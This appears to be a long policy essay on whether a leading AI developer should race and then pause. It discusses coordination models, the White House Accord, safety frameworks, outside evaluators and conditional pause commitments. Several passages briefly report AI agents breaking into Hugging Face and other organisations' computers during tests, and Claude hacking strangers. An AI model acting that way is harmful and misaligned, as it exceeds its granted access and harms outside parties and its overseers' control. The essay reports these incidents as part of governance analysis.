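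The plan also requires the developer to recognise when to stop. Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is nearby but not where the edge is, and he thinks the driver should stop at once. A company that means to stop at the last safe moment is relying on its tests to identify that moment. If it stops too early, it spends its lead studying AI that may behave differently from the dangerous kind, and if it stops too late, the lead is no use.

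### When the leader pauses and the follower races

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) whether companies that care only about profit would ever behave like this. In their model, two companies each choose how fast to develop AI, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, the level of capability people know how to handle, rises at a constant rate slower than full speed.

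There is no danger while the leading company is below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster could happen at any time and would end both companies' profits for good. The danger grows as the leading company gets further above the threshold. A pause doesn't make the world safe immediately, because existing AI remains dangerous until the threshold catches up with it.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In "racing", both companies always go at full speed. In "pacing", a company that is behind races, and the leader goes a certain distance above the threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. The follower can race without adding to the danger because only the most advanced AI creates risk. If the companies are level, they advance together at the speed of the threshold, or both wait for it if they are slightly above it. If they are too far above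 it, they both race.

For example, suppose the threshold rises at half of full speed, and the leader pauses when it is three months of full-speed work ahead of its rival and two months' work above the threshold. The threshold would take four months to reach the leader's level, but the rival would take only three. Both companies would then be half a month's work above the threshold, and under pacing they would wait together for one more month. So the lead covers the first three months of the leader's pause, but the fourth requires the rival to agree to pause too. If the leader expects the rival to keep racing after catching up, it has reason to start racing again itself.

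Whether pacing or racing is stable, meaning neither company would gain by behaving differently, depends mainly on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold.

- If the danger is low, racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- At intermediate levels, both are stable, and what happens depends on what each company expects of the other.
- If the danger is high, pacing is stable and racing is not.

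A simple case shows how high the danger has to be before pacing is even attractive. Let b be the yearly growth in each company's profits when both race, v the speed of the safety threshold, r the yearly discount rate and λ the yearly hazard, which stays the same however far above the threshold the companies go. Starting level and at the threshold, with yearly profits of 1, racing for ever is worth 1/(r − b + λ) to each company and pacing for ever is worth 1/(r − vb). Pacing is worth more when

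λ > (1 − v)b.

If racing together would raise profits by 10% a year and the threshold moves at half speed, the hazard must exceed 5% a year before the companies prefer not to race. At 4%, both would rather race because they discount the distant future and count only their own losses, even though a constant hazard is certain to destroy them eventually.

Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies gave any weight to the harm that a disaster does to everyone else. The careful developer's motives therefore matter here, whereas in the Armstrong model a leader's values made no difference to how safely it could build. Patience and faster safety research would also help. But even if safety advanced almost as fast as capabilities can, at some levels of danger each company would still race if it expected the other to.

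In the basic model, each company can see exactly how advanced the other is. In a later version, a company's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. The longer the delay before deployment, the bigger the lead a company can build in secret before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break away. Anthropic's staff already use better models than the public can. This version also assumes that hidden capabilities cause no danger until deployment, which is optimistic, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal test.

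The model also leaves out one benefit of a lead, which is that a real company could move researchers and chips to safety work during a pause. In the model, safety improves at the same rate whatever the companies do, so a leader that pauses can only wait.

### If nobody can see who has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was very hard to get an "enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down.

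Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and study why stopping together is difficult. In this earlier model, published in July, two companies develop AI at the same speed until they stop, and a company that stops can't restart. The danger comes only from developing more advanced AI, so it ends when both have stopped.

If each company can see immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. Each company weighs how much its future profits would grow if it went slightly further while its rival stood still against the risk of causing a disaster. Suppose another month would raise all its future profits by 2% but carry a 3% risk of losing them. It would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too. It can safely stop first because it knows the rival will see this and then face the same choice.

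This reasoning fails if companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A company that stops alone gives up profits, and the danger continues because its rival carries on. If the delay is long enough, both companies may race for ever because each expects the other to, and disaster is then certain. With faster detection they do eventually stop, but each wants to confirm that the other has stopped first. They therefore go too far, by an amount that is at most roughly proportional to the average delay. If development carries a 3% risk of disaster a month and a company takes four months to notice that its rival has stopped, the risk during the delay is about 11%. If it notices within a week, the risk is less than 1%.

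Whether companies stop also depends on how much they trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company thinks its rival might be one that never stops. If they trust each other too little, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing for ever are both possible. With high trust, two companies that are both willing to stop almost always do. When trust is moderate, a small improvement in monitoring can prevent an early stop that would otherwise have happened. If a company will soon find out whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first, so both may wait. Only a larger improvement makes an early stop possible again.

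A developer that thinks badly of its rivals will therefore find it harder to stop, even if it is wrong about them. This may apply to Anthropic, which Zarkesh complains has a motive to distrust OpenAI.

Amodei's proposal for embedded outside evaluators would shorten the delay, since they could report whether a company had really stopped. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banking supervisors, Amodei's precedent, work only because serious government penalties back them up. In *Racing to Ruin*, companies will stop without penalties if they can see whether their rival has stopped, but only because each wants to stop once the other does. If a company would rather continue whatever its rival does, evaluators can report that it has broken its promise to stop but can't make it stop.

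### Three companies and a common rule

Gan's November 2026 model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the difference between restraint by one company and restraint by all. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses a fixed share for making AI more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

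During the period, danger builds up with every month that a powerful model is in use and with each step up in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of danger, and a year of research at the 5% level cuts the danger at each later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all three. If they avoid one, they compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A one-year head start over two rivals who are level with each other raises a company's chance of winning the prize from a third to 55%.

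When the three companies race, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under the common rule that would maximise their joint profits, each spends 0.06%, the period lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 5.8%.

The companies race because each gets only part of the benefit of slowing down. If all three delayed by a month, everyone's chance of survival would rise by about 8%. Each company causes a third of the danger, so if only one delayed, the improvement would be just under 3%. That company would also lose nearly 3% of its expected profits, mostly because its rivals would become more likely to win the prize. The gain and loss cancel out, so it has no reason to slow down. If all three delayed together, nobody's chance of winning would change, and each company would lose only about 0.25%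 of its expected profits because they would arrive later.

The next table shows what happens when one company holds back and the others choose their best response.

| Restrained company's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk if only one company holds back | Risk if all three do | Share of the common rule's benefit that one company achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
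| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 5.8% | 27% |

A company that all but gives up capability research therefore cuts the risk by 18 percentage points, which is much less than a common rule achieves but still a large reduction. Most of it comes from the assumption that this company causes a third of the danger. Even if the rivals didn't respond at all, the risk would fall to about 61%, because the company would no longer be causing its third. In reality, a careful company might cause less than a third, and its holding back would then help less.

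These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that racing companies would spend 50% on research. The model therefore shows how much a common rule would help if a race were that fast and dangerous, but it can't show that a race would be. A common rule reduces a 25% risk to 3.8%, a gain of 21 points instead of 69. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of competition makes the companies settle on 50%. The typical AI researcher's estimate is lower than that, although it doesn't assume a full-speed takeoff.

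The model can't test a plan to race ahead and then pause, because each company keeps to one research share. But its timing shows how hard the plan would be to carry out. At full speed, AI covers the second half of the distance in the last three months, and three quarters of the danger falls in that half. A leader that stops three months before the end avoids most of the danger for the time being, but if it recognises the stopping point a few weeks late, it has already taken on much of that danger.

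In this model, companies race mainly for the chance to get ahead. If every company published its capability research immediately, nobody could gain a lead, and all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan warns that in practice companies delay releases and keep some research private. Foreign rivals could also use whatever the companies published. Still, his result is a problem for the view that a lead is mainly a source of safety.

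### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the American president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. It also agreed to bring in an independent auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI.

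In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, because each company still chooses its own research share, and arriving a month earlier still improves its chance of winning the prize by as much as before. Adding a voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't help, because each company would gain by breaking it.

The audits could still make the race less dangerous. If they led every company to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. That is a slightly bigger reduction than one company achieves by almost stopping. But the companies would also respond to the improved safety by racing faster, using all the remaining 75% for capability research and none for customers. If they devoted the same share to safety under a common rule, the risk would be 4.1%. The accord doesn't require companies to devote five times as much computing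 power to safety, and Gan doesn't try to measure how well the audits would work.

### A month, a year or many years

The value of a lead depends on how much time safety work needs. Amodei, who hopes for an extra year or two, writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways. Using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

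Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. He thinks it will take many years. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks the plan probably needs an international agreement. In July his group, the AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

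A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* guesses, with "very low confidence", that replacing a token safety effort with a well-run one-year pause would cut the risk from about 40% to 20%. This is equivalent to cutting the remaining risk by 5.6% each month, which is closer to Amodei's estimate. In Gan's model, the best common rule that delays the end of the takeoff period by no more than a year cuts the risk from 75% to 47%, a smaller proportional reduction.

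CA23, by contrast, predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead time to use. The table applies the different rates to a hypothetical developer whose AI would carry a 20% risk without a pause.

| Length of pause | Risk if each month cuts it by 2% | By 5.6% | By 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 19.6% | 18.9% | 18.3% |
| 3 months | 18.8% | 16.8% | 15.4% |
| 1 year | 15.7% | 10% | 7.1% |
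| 2 years | 12.3% | 5% | 2.5% |

At all of these rates, a month removes less than two points of risk. Amodei and Lifland could both accept the right-hand columns and still disagree, because Amodei is asking whether the risk can fall a lot and Lifland is asking whether it can become very small. But if CA23 is right about the lead, Anthropic can't get Amodei's year just by using up its lead. Other companies would have to slow down too, as Amodei's pacing plan proposes.

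A defender of spending the lead could reply that a month at the end of the takeoff period is worth far more than a month today. Gan assumes that, for the same computing power, capability research is ten times as fast at the end of that period as at the beginning. If safety research sped up as much, one month at the end would produce as much progress as ten at the beginning, and at the 5.6% rate it would cut a 20% risk to about 11%. Gan's own model doesn't include this speedup, since safety knowledge grows at a constant rate in it.

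The most important disagreement about short leads is probably whether AI can do most of the safety work. Lifland calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous". The researchers would be relying on the same system they had paused to find out whether they could trust, and they would have only weeks to check its work. AI could quickly run thousands of experiments with clear results, but people may still need a long time to decide whether an argument for the safety of its successor is sound.

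Lifland would also use the lead earlier, by having the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. It would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Pausing early reduces the risk of stopping only after AI has become dangerous, and it leaves time for diplomacy, which takes more than a few weeks. Alexander's late pause gives researchers better AI to study and to use in their work. A company or country with a short lead can't do both, because an early pause would use up the time needed for a late one.

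### Would a leader stop?

Under the plan, the careful developer stops when its AI is more valuable than ever and a rival is close behind. Anthropic would still have large bills to pay during the pause. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysing the documents for Anthropic's share sale, reports $29.2 billion of longer-term computing commitments for 2027, or about $7.3 billion every three months. Anthropic also has two agreements with SpaceX that cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. It can cancel them from early 2027, but only with 90 days' notice, which is as long as the lead in the example above.

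A pause in training would not waste all of this money, because Anthropic could keep selling its existing models and use the spare chips for safety research. It would lose more if customers left once a rival had a better model, and if it lost investors who expected it to stay ahead. Karpf thinks Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can't be aligned, and observes that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not to delay the share sale. That is fair evidence of Anthropic's priorities, though delaying the sale would not by itself have made any model safer.

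The American government may also object to a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI "then nothing else matters". A company that stopped on its own could expect officials to accuse it of helping China. Anthropic itself has expressed doubt about stopping alone, saying that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

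Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks shows that it will sacrifice some progress. But the delay is weak evidence of what the company would do if a pause meant losing first place, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and smaller-scale research is continuing. Anthropic has also promised to delay when it has a significant lead, but it could reasonably decide that a lead of less than a month isn't significant, in which case the promise wouldn't apply.

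The evidence for stopping will probably also be ambiguous. Discussing agreements to pause if others do, Irving argues that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence that depends on predicting one another's behaviour. A leader deciding when to stop would have to interpret unclear safety tests and guess how far behind its rivals are. If it underestimated the danger, it would also see less reason to pause, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where companies facing a low hazard always race. Amodei has reportedly said that the chance of things going wrong is "not all that high", which is a bad sign for the plan if he would still think so when deciding whether to stop.

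In his November essay, Amodei writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The legislation he outlines would let the government block a company from training a frontier model or using it internally if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Lifland expects bitter disputes over these decisions, but he supports giving the government this power because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

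## Influencing rivals by staying or by stopping

A law that lets the government hold back one frontier company would hold back its rivals too. Amodei thinks a company at the frontier can help bring about such laws, and can influence its rivals before any law exists. He thinks k in the formula is negative, meaning that rivals run less risk because Anthropic is there. But a company can also try to influence its rivals by stopping publicly, so a fair comparison has to count any influence stopping would have.

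### How a practice spreads

In the race to the top, a company adopts a safety practice and publicizes it. Recruits, and sometimes customers, choose the company because of it. Rivals notice that they are losing people and copy the practice. Regulators can then require it of everyone, because several companies have shown that it is workable.

Amodei describes the middle steps from experience. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. He doesn't say which practices he means or which companies went on to adopt them. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that recruits who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise the practice to please their new employer, which would give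 rivals an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care.

Recruitment also spreads cheap practices more easily than expensive ones. Suppose a practice would cost a rival $20 million a year, and without it the rival would lose eight researchers a year, each worth an extra $5 million to keep. The rival would copy the practice, because spending $20 million would save it $40 million. If the practice is a three-month pause that could cost billions of dollars in sales, no realistic number of lost recruits would make copying it worthwhile. Recruitment can spread practices such as publishing reports and testing better, but only a law or an agreement is likely to spread a pause.

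### Safety frameworks

Published safety frameworks are the best-known candidate for a practice that spread this way.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first scaling policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promise to publish frameworks |
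| February 2025 | Meta publishes a framework and xAI a draft |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, which makes frameworks compulsory for large developers |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

The order fits Amodei's account, but others were also pushing companies to adopt safety policies. The testing organisation METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped to develop the idea of a scaling policy. The British government asked leading companies to set out their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. In October, OpenAI said it was already working on its own. Meta and xAI published theirs only shortly before the deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul.

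Anthropic's clearest contribution was a template for the promises the companies made in Seoul. They promised to set risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Anthropic had promised much the same eight months earlier. CA23, who thinks the company's strategy is deeply flawed, still credits it with probably having improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

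Exceptions to safety frameworks can spread between companies, as the frameworks themselves can. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival, OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework. Either company might have added its clause anyway, but companies might also have adopted the original frameworks anyway. If Anthropic's example made it easier for rivals to promise restraint, it may also have made it easier for them to add exceptions.

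### A California law

SB 53 is a test of the last step, in which regulators turn a voluntary practice into a rule. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in early 2025, after the governor had vetoed his stronger bill the previous autumn. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. The legislature passed it five days later, and the governor signed it on 29 September. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that the company preferred a single federal policy but backed the California bill because Congress had not acted quickly enough.

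Amodei says Anthropic played a key role when supporting regulation was politically dangerous, and that it argued for a stronger law than the one that passed. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and an opponent of the company, gave it even more credit. He called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Both men had reasons to exaggerate, since Amodei was defending his record and Sacks was accusing Anthropic of frightening people into passing rules that suit it.

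Anthropic probably played a smaller role than either man claims, since Wiener had been working on the bill for months before the company endorsed it. Support from a company that the law would regulate may still have made it easier for the governor to sign. But Anthropic had told him in 2024 that the benefits of the earlier bill probably outweighed its costs, and he vetoed that one.

Of the examples here, SB 53 is the most useful to defenders of the influence version, because the law binds companies that would have ignored Anthropic's example. But a company may not have to build frontier AI to have this kind of influence, since the bill's sponsors included Encode, an advocacy group that builds no AI. A defender of Anthropic has to claim that lawmakers listened to the company because it was at the frontier. That is plausible, since a company with customers and large revenues can testify that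 it could comply and still make money.

### Outside evaluators

Events moved much faster with embedded evaluators, outsiders who would have the same access as employees. Amodei proposed them in an essay on 12 September 2026 and committed Anthropic to the proposal. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Hassabis agreed with the essay within hours (Trent 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). The White House accord, which provides for independent auditors, followed on 29 September. Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators by the end of November.

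Altman, Musk and Hassabis were plainly responding to Amodei, so this is better evidence of influence than the frameworks are. But agreeing with an essay doesn't commit a company to anything, and an auditor who visits is a weaker check than an evaluator who can see what employees see. The government also had its own reasons to want more scrutiny. AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests that summer, which would have worried officials even if Amodei had written nothing.

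Trent is more cynical and thinks Anthropic uses existential risk as marketing. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that preserves the existing order benefits the company in front. This gives rivals a reason to be wary of adopting rules that Anthropic wrote, though it doesn't make outside evaluation a bad idea.

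### Amodei's answer to Calvin

The fullest defence of the strategy came in October 2026, after the leak of a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at Encode, wrote on 19 October that Anthropic's answer to the resulting criticism still did not address the central issue. Amodei replied at length two days later. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, counted nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially and made AI safer.

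The decision that hurt Anthropic most may have been delaying Mythos. Anthropic had its first models of that class in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime it shared them only with a few organisations that defend computer systems. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. The other decisions include supporting export controls, refusing to sell to companies controlled from China, clashing with the US Department of War, and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

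Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, but weaker evidence that rivals then do the same. His account of biological weapons is evidence against that influence, because he says rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict filters as a selling point against it, which means some customers reward the company with weaker filters. The Mythos delay gave defenders several months to prepare, which is valuable even if no rival copies it. In the comparison, that benefit counts under Anthropic's own conduct, where it lowers c.

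Calvin listed nine complaints too. Besides those about computing deals and the scaling policy, they include an in-house chip team, heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research, and Claude now leading 26% of AI development tasks. He also objected to a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked strangers. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that the chips, the computing deals and the computing power used for research are ordinary business that predates his call for pacing, and that the changes to the scaling policy were necessary for flexibility. Amodei also said that the letter, the draft bill and the comment that "you can't do safety from second place" could have been handled better.

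"Ordinary business" is a fair description of a chip team, but such business also speeds up the field and puts pressure on rivals, so under premise 4 Amodei must count it against the strategy. He does name a benefit, which is that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" if Anthropic is at the frontier. A close second is also at the frontier, so this benefit doesn't justify a push for first place.

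Rivals also change for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. OpenAI's pause in August came after its own agents broke into Hugging Face. Developers publish frameworks in California because the law now requires them to. Staff at the companies press for changes too. Nobody has separated these causes, so an estimate of k for Anthropic could be slightly negative or slightly positive.

Critics can also influence Anthropic. Mowshowitz thought the leaked bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. By the end of November Amodei was writing that any federal bill should primarily set a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He had campaigned against a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025, so he may have returned to his earlier view. But the order of events is what one would expect if people who build no AI had changed a frontier company's position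 in six weeks.

### Closing in public

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, thinks a frontier company, no matter which, should shut down and say why. The company would announce that powerful AI could end the human race, that it doesn't know how to make the technology safe, and that it refuses to be responsible for building it.

Dickens's main argument is that the announcement would influence governments and other AI companies. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because its product was too dangerous, governments would find it much harder to treat the danger as hype. Several AI companies have said that they might prefer to slow down but that the others would carry on. If one company stopped, it would show that coordination might be possible. He thinks the shutdown would probably not solve the problem, but that it has a better chance than racing while doing some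 safety research on the side.

He also answers the objection that a company can't do safety research after it has closed. He thinks the research that companies do now has little effect on the risk of an AI takeover. A company could also stop building AI without closing, and spend its whole budget on safety and coordination until the money ran out. Its researchers could study existing models or negotiate access to other companies' newer ones. Dickens can hardly think of a worse excuse for risking everyone's lives than fear of a lawsuit from investors, and he believes that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would allow it to close.

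One reader replied that the public would notice only if OpenAI or Anthropic closed, because people would assume that a weaker company was losing money and had invented a noble reason for closing. This matters for Amodei's argument because it means that being at the frontier gives Anthropic more influence if it stops, as well as if it stays.

In the first invented case, the careful developer has a 10% risk and a 40% chance of coming first. Suppose that closing delays powerful AI by three months, and that each month of preparation cuts the risk by 2%. The table uses the formula to show how much closing would also have to cut the rivals' risk for the world to be as safe as if the developer had stayed.

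| Rivals' risk | Effect of staying on rivals' risk | Cut that closing must achieve | Chance needed that closing leads to an agreement that halves the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 15% | 30% |
| 20% | Lowers it by a tenth | 21% | 43% |
| 12% | None | 0.8% | 2% |
| 12% | Lowers it by a tenth | 7% | 14% |

People who think Anthropic's closest rival is nearly as careful as Anthropic should therefore take Dickens's argument seriously, even if they expect the closure to fail. People who think the rivals are twice as dangerous should do so only if they believe the closure has a substantial chance of success.

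A company can close only once, which favours waiting until the danger is clearer, provided the company really would close then. Dickens asks anyone who takes this view to say under what conditions the company should shut down, how people will know when those conditions are met, and why anyone should expect the company to follow through. Amodei's condition for stopping is that nobody can build AI safely, but he hasn't said what evidence would convince him of this.

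### Stop unilaterally and raise awareness

Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* criticizes a broader version of this idea, SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). By his definition, its supporters think that companies worried about AI must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Supporters also think worried employees should quit, even if they work on safety and even if their company is better than its competitors, and that worried countries should restrict AI even if no others do.

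Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. Plan C covers everything else, including his backup plan for the careful companies to pause together near the end. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his case roughly as follows. Plan A is best but probably won't happen, so Plan C will have worked in a large share of the futures that go well. Plan C needs people inside the companies who take the danger seriously. If those people all leave, Plan C becomes much less likely to work and Plan A becomes slightly more likely at best, though Alexander doubts that leaving would help Plan A at all.

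The formula can represent his worry. If a wave of resignations removed the most careful staff and raised the careful developer's risk from 10% to 12%, the overall risk in the first invented case would rise from 16% to 16.8%. The publicity would have to cut everyone's risk by about a twentieth to offset that increase.

Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes depend on Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He accepts that the world as a whole should prepare for both, but doubts that each person or group has to. He also thinks many actions help both plans. For example, public understanding of the danger helps in negotiating a global pause and also puts pressure on companies that are still racing. Extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C, but he expects reasonable ones to help it on balance, though he is unsure. Unlike Alexander, he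 starts from the view that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself and compares it with the openly nationalistic argument that America must win. The tone is different, but in both cases people argue that powerful AI is dangerous and that they, as the good guys, should therefore build it before the bad guys do. Buterin applies a test from Alexander's earlier writing, which praised logical debate as a weapon that is stronger in the hands of people who are right. Racing fails this test because it works equally well for anyone convinced of their own goodness.

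Alexander replies that he too favours bargains that benefit everyone, and he accepts that the most worried companies may fail to arrange a pause (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). Buterin's objection still applies to the period before the pause, because under Plan C the worried companies first widen their lead as much as they can. Every developer that believes it is the careful one would do the same, which is how the hypothetical newcomers in the earlier example raised the risk from 20% to 23%.

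### What one resignation did

Jacob Coxon's departure shows what one person can achieve by quitting. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then, from 2026, at Anthropic. He had considered Anthropic more cautious, and his choosing it for its reputation for care is an example of the race to the top's second step. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving the industry, writing that AI's own builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade.

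Coxon's public departure prompted Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, to back Coxon in public. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Hubinger put the risk that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to make sure AI beyond human abilities would obey its creators, though he rated the risk from current models as low. He probably would not have said this that day if Coxon had left quietly. His words carried weight because he still worked there, which suggests that staff can raise awareness without resigning, at least at a company that tolerates it.

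The resignation's second traceable effect was to make Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, face a question on national television about whether AI could kill all humans. Anderson Cooper asked it in an interview later that month, in words close to Hubinger's. Amodei changed the subject to Coxon and insisted that Coxon had not been complaining mainly about Anthropic. According to Soares, Coxon rejected that account almost immediately.

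Coxon's influence on policy is much less certain. Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days after the resignation, but he had signed a statement about pacing in July, and he writes that he had become convinced "over the last few months", partly because AI had been advancing so fast since the summer. Coxon may have affected the timing or urgency of his call. Coxon can't have prompted the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to suspend AI development until a federal regulator exists, because newspapers were already reporting it the day after he resigned, and such a bill takes more than a day to draft.

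Mowshowitz thinks it is obvious that resignations like Coxon's work. They do attract attention, and the company's safety work suffers little when the person leaving trains models, as Coxon did. But Coxon's case is a poor guide to what would happen if Anthropic lost its safety researchers, or if resignations became so common that reporters stopped covering them.

### Promises to stop if others stop

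A conditional commitment is a middle option between racing and stopping alone, in which a company promises to stop if named rivals do. The company loses no ground to those rivals whether or not they agree, because it stops only if they do. The promise also gives it an answer to the charge that it uses its competitors as an excuse to keep going, since it has told them exactly what would make it stop.

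Whether a conditional promise to stop works depends heavily on its wording. Suppose three companies each promise to stop once the other two have stopped. Even if all three are sincere, none will ever stop, because each is waiting for the others. If they instead promise to stop on a fixed date provided that all three have signed, then once the third signs, all of them are committed to stopping on that date. A company can also make its promise meaningless by naming too many rivals, since a condition that includes every developer in the world will probably never be met.

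Irving proposes a limited pause in which one company stops first and resumes if nobody follows. He accuses Alexander of attacking a strawman by treating unilateral stopping as permanent. A company acting alone can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is far easier than negotiating a definition with rivals, and can adapt it later as others join. If the company has a three-month lead and gives its rivals a month to respond, it risks about a month of that lead. In return, it finds out whether the others would carry on, which is a real test of premise 1. Alexander thinks persuading companies to make conditional promises would be simpler, but Irving doubts that they would act on the ambiguous evidence involved.

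Nobody has yet tried either approach with a full pause. In July 2026, however, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. They said this was needed because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

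The signatories didn't promise to stop, or ask their employers to. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge means that people know something, know that the others know it, and so on. If a manager at OpenAI and a manager at Google both want to slow down but keep it private, neither gains much from the other's view. Once both have said so in public, each can propose a joint pause with less fear of looking naive.

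The list of names is also relevant to the safety difference. It includes Amodei and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Their signatures make it harder to argue that Anthropic's rivals are run by people who don't understand the danger, though they don't prove that the signers' companies would be careful under pressure. The signatures also suggest that OpenAI and Google would face pressure from their own staff if Anthropic were gone.

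### A number the companies could share

Companies that make a conditional commitment need a way to measure when they have reached the agreed stopping point. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word or piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the right answer a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity is another way to express the same quantity. It equals e raised to the power of the loss, which is 4 in this case. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

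In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures and admitted that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. He judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used the figures to calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since. Outsiders could not have measured this acceleration without the disclosure.

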